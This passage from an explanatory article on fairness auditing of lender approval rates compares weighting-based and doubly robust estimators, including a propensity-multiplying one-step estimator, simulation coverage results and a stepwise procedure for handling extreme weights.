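They also showed that the regression is doubly robust in a sense, because it gives the right mean if either the outcome or the inverse of the propensity is linear in the covariates. Ben-Michael and colleagues similarly note that averaging the predictions of a linear regression is the same as using a particular set of balancing weights. *Comment* (Tsiatis and Davidian, 2007), another response to the original paper, describes two schools of thought on such problems, one based on likelihood and the other on weighting. The results above suggest that the two schools' methods are more alike than this division implies.

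Both sides have a good case, but the reply is more useful to an auditor. Nobody knows in advance whether real data resemble the original simulation or the reversed one, and Robins and colleagues add that when weights vary this much, you usually can't find out from the data. They conclude that an analyst should either not estimate the mean for the full population or show how the answer changes under different models of the outcome and the propensity. Regression looked so good because its predictions were nearly perfect, which a lender's data will rarely allow.

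The estimator in the last row of the table is the best choice for approval rates. The auditor fits a logistic regression of approval on the covariates among the group's members, weighting each by 1/π̂_a(x), and averages its predictions over all applicants. If the regression has an intercept, the weighted residuals sum to zero, so the correction term disappears and the estimate always lies between 0 and 1. With 1,000 people, correct propensities and a wrong outcome model, the linear version of this estimator had a typical error of 1.4, against 1.7 for the unweighted regression. The weighting therefore gives modest protection against a wrong outcome model, with little downside.

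### Multiplying by the propensity instead

Rudoler and colleagues have a doubly robust estimator that never divides by a propensity. Let D̂(x) be an estimate of P(Y=1 | X=x), the approval rate among everyone with covariates x whatever their group, and let n_a be the number of members of group a. Their one-step estimator is

(1/n_a) · [ sum over everyone of π̂_a(x) · (Y − D̂(x)) + sum over members of group a of D̂(x) ].

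The second sum averages the predictions over the group's members. The first sum corrects the predictions, weighting each person's residual in proportion to their probability of belonging to the group. Someone with a propensity of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.01 instead of 100.

In the two-neighbourhood example, a useless model might predict 50% for everybody. The high-income neighbourhood has 73 approvals, 23 more than predicted, and the low-income one has 27, which is 23 fewer. The correction is 0.7 × 23 − 0.3 × 23 = 9.2, and the predictions for group a's 100 members add up to 50, so the estimate is (50 + 9.2) / 100 = 59.2%. With correct predictions of 73% and 27%, the residuals cancel within each neighbourhood, and the estimate is again 59.2% even if the propensities are wrong.

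That figure should look familiar, because membership weights gave it too. The estimator's target is

E[ P(Y=1 | X) | A=a ],

which applies everyone's approval rates to the group's own covariates, and membership weighting converges to the same quantity. So the estimator is not a stable way to get a standardised rate. It avoids unstable weights because its target doesn't require knowing how the lender treats members of the group where they are rare. As an estimate of the raw rate, it has the same bias as membership weighting, however narrow the interval.

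The estimator also requires data on who belongs to the group. If the lender used π̂_a(x) in place of membership for its 50,000 recent applicants, each person would contribute π̂_a(x) · (Y − D̂(x)) + π̂_a(x) · D̂(x) = π̂_a(x) · Y, so the outcome model would cancel and leave only membership weighting.

For its own target, the estimator has an attractive error formula. Apart from a term that shrinks like 1/n, the bias is

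−E[ (π̂_a(X) − π_a(X)) · (D̂(X) − P(Y=1 | X)) ] / P(A=a).

If both models are 10 points too high everywhere and the group is half of the population, the estimate is only 2 points too low. The formula divides by the group's overall share, so it can still magnify errors when the group is very small.

Rudoler and colleagues tested how often a 95% interval for the gap between two groups contained the true value of this target. They fitted the two models to one set of records and calculated the estimate on another 2,000 records. The wrong models left out squared terms that the true probabilities depended on.

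| Outcome model | Group model | 500 training records | 10,000 training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right form | Right form | 91.7% | 95.0% |
| Right form | Wrong form | 90.3% | 95.0% |
| Wrong form | Right form | 87.3% | 94.7% |
| Wrong form | Wrong form | 67.9% | 72.0% |

One model of the right form was enough to keep the average error near zero, even with 500 training records. But the intervals include little of the uncertainty from fitting the models, so with few training records they were too narrow even when both models had the right form. When both had the wrong form, the estimated gap was about 1.6 points too small at either training size. In another simulation, which used boosted trees instead of regressions, interval coverage was again too low at the smallest training sizes.

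In a simpler simulation, Rudoler and colleagues' corrected intervals still had better coverage, at every combination of sample sizes, than intervals that treated the fitted model's predictions as the truth. In the Adult census data, the correction made little difference to the estimated gap between men and women in the probability of a high income, which was 18.0 percentage points with the correction and 17.8 without. The correction widened the interval from 17.0–18.5 points to 17.0–19.1.

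If the lender split its 4,000 research records evenly between training and estimation, it would have 2,000 for training, which is between the two sizes in the table. A bootstrap that refits both models would be a sensible check on the interval. The published method handles only two groups at a time.

### A procedure for an auditor

Collecting more records like the heavily weighted ones adds information without changing the target or relying on a model. Suppose the auditor in the running example could find 90 more members of the group with the rare covariates, chosen without regard to the lender's decisions. A hundred people would then split the total weight previously carried by ten, each with a weight of 10, and the ESS would rise from 85 to 636. Finding these people may be slow or illegal, but adding their 90 applications would improve precision more than the cap did, without the cap's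 bias.

An auditor could work through the options in this order:

1. Choose the target first. The remaining steps are for a standardised rate.
2. Normalise the weights and calculate each group's ESS. If the margin of error is acceptable and the covariates balance, stop there.
3. If a few weights dominate, compare the predicted and actual numbers of group members among the records with the lowest propensities. If they disagree, recalibrate the propensities or switch to balancing weights, then check again.
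4. If the large weights are right, drop any covariate that the audit has no good reason to adjust for, and look for more labelled records where the group is rare.
5. Fit the weighted logistic regression of the outcome, and compare its estimate with the plain weighted average and with an unweighted regression. If they differ by more than the gap under investigation, report all three and draw no conclusion about the full population.
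6. As a last resort, trim or use overlap weights. Name the new population in the finding, state how many applicants it leaves out and who they are, and give their raw approval rates by group separately.

A cap belongs in step 6 too, because it also changes the population. The auditor should publish the uncapped estimate next to it.
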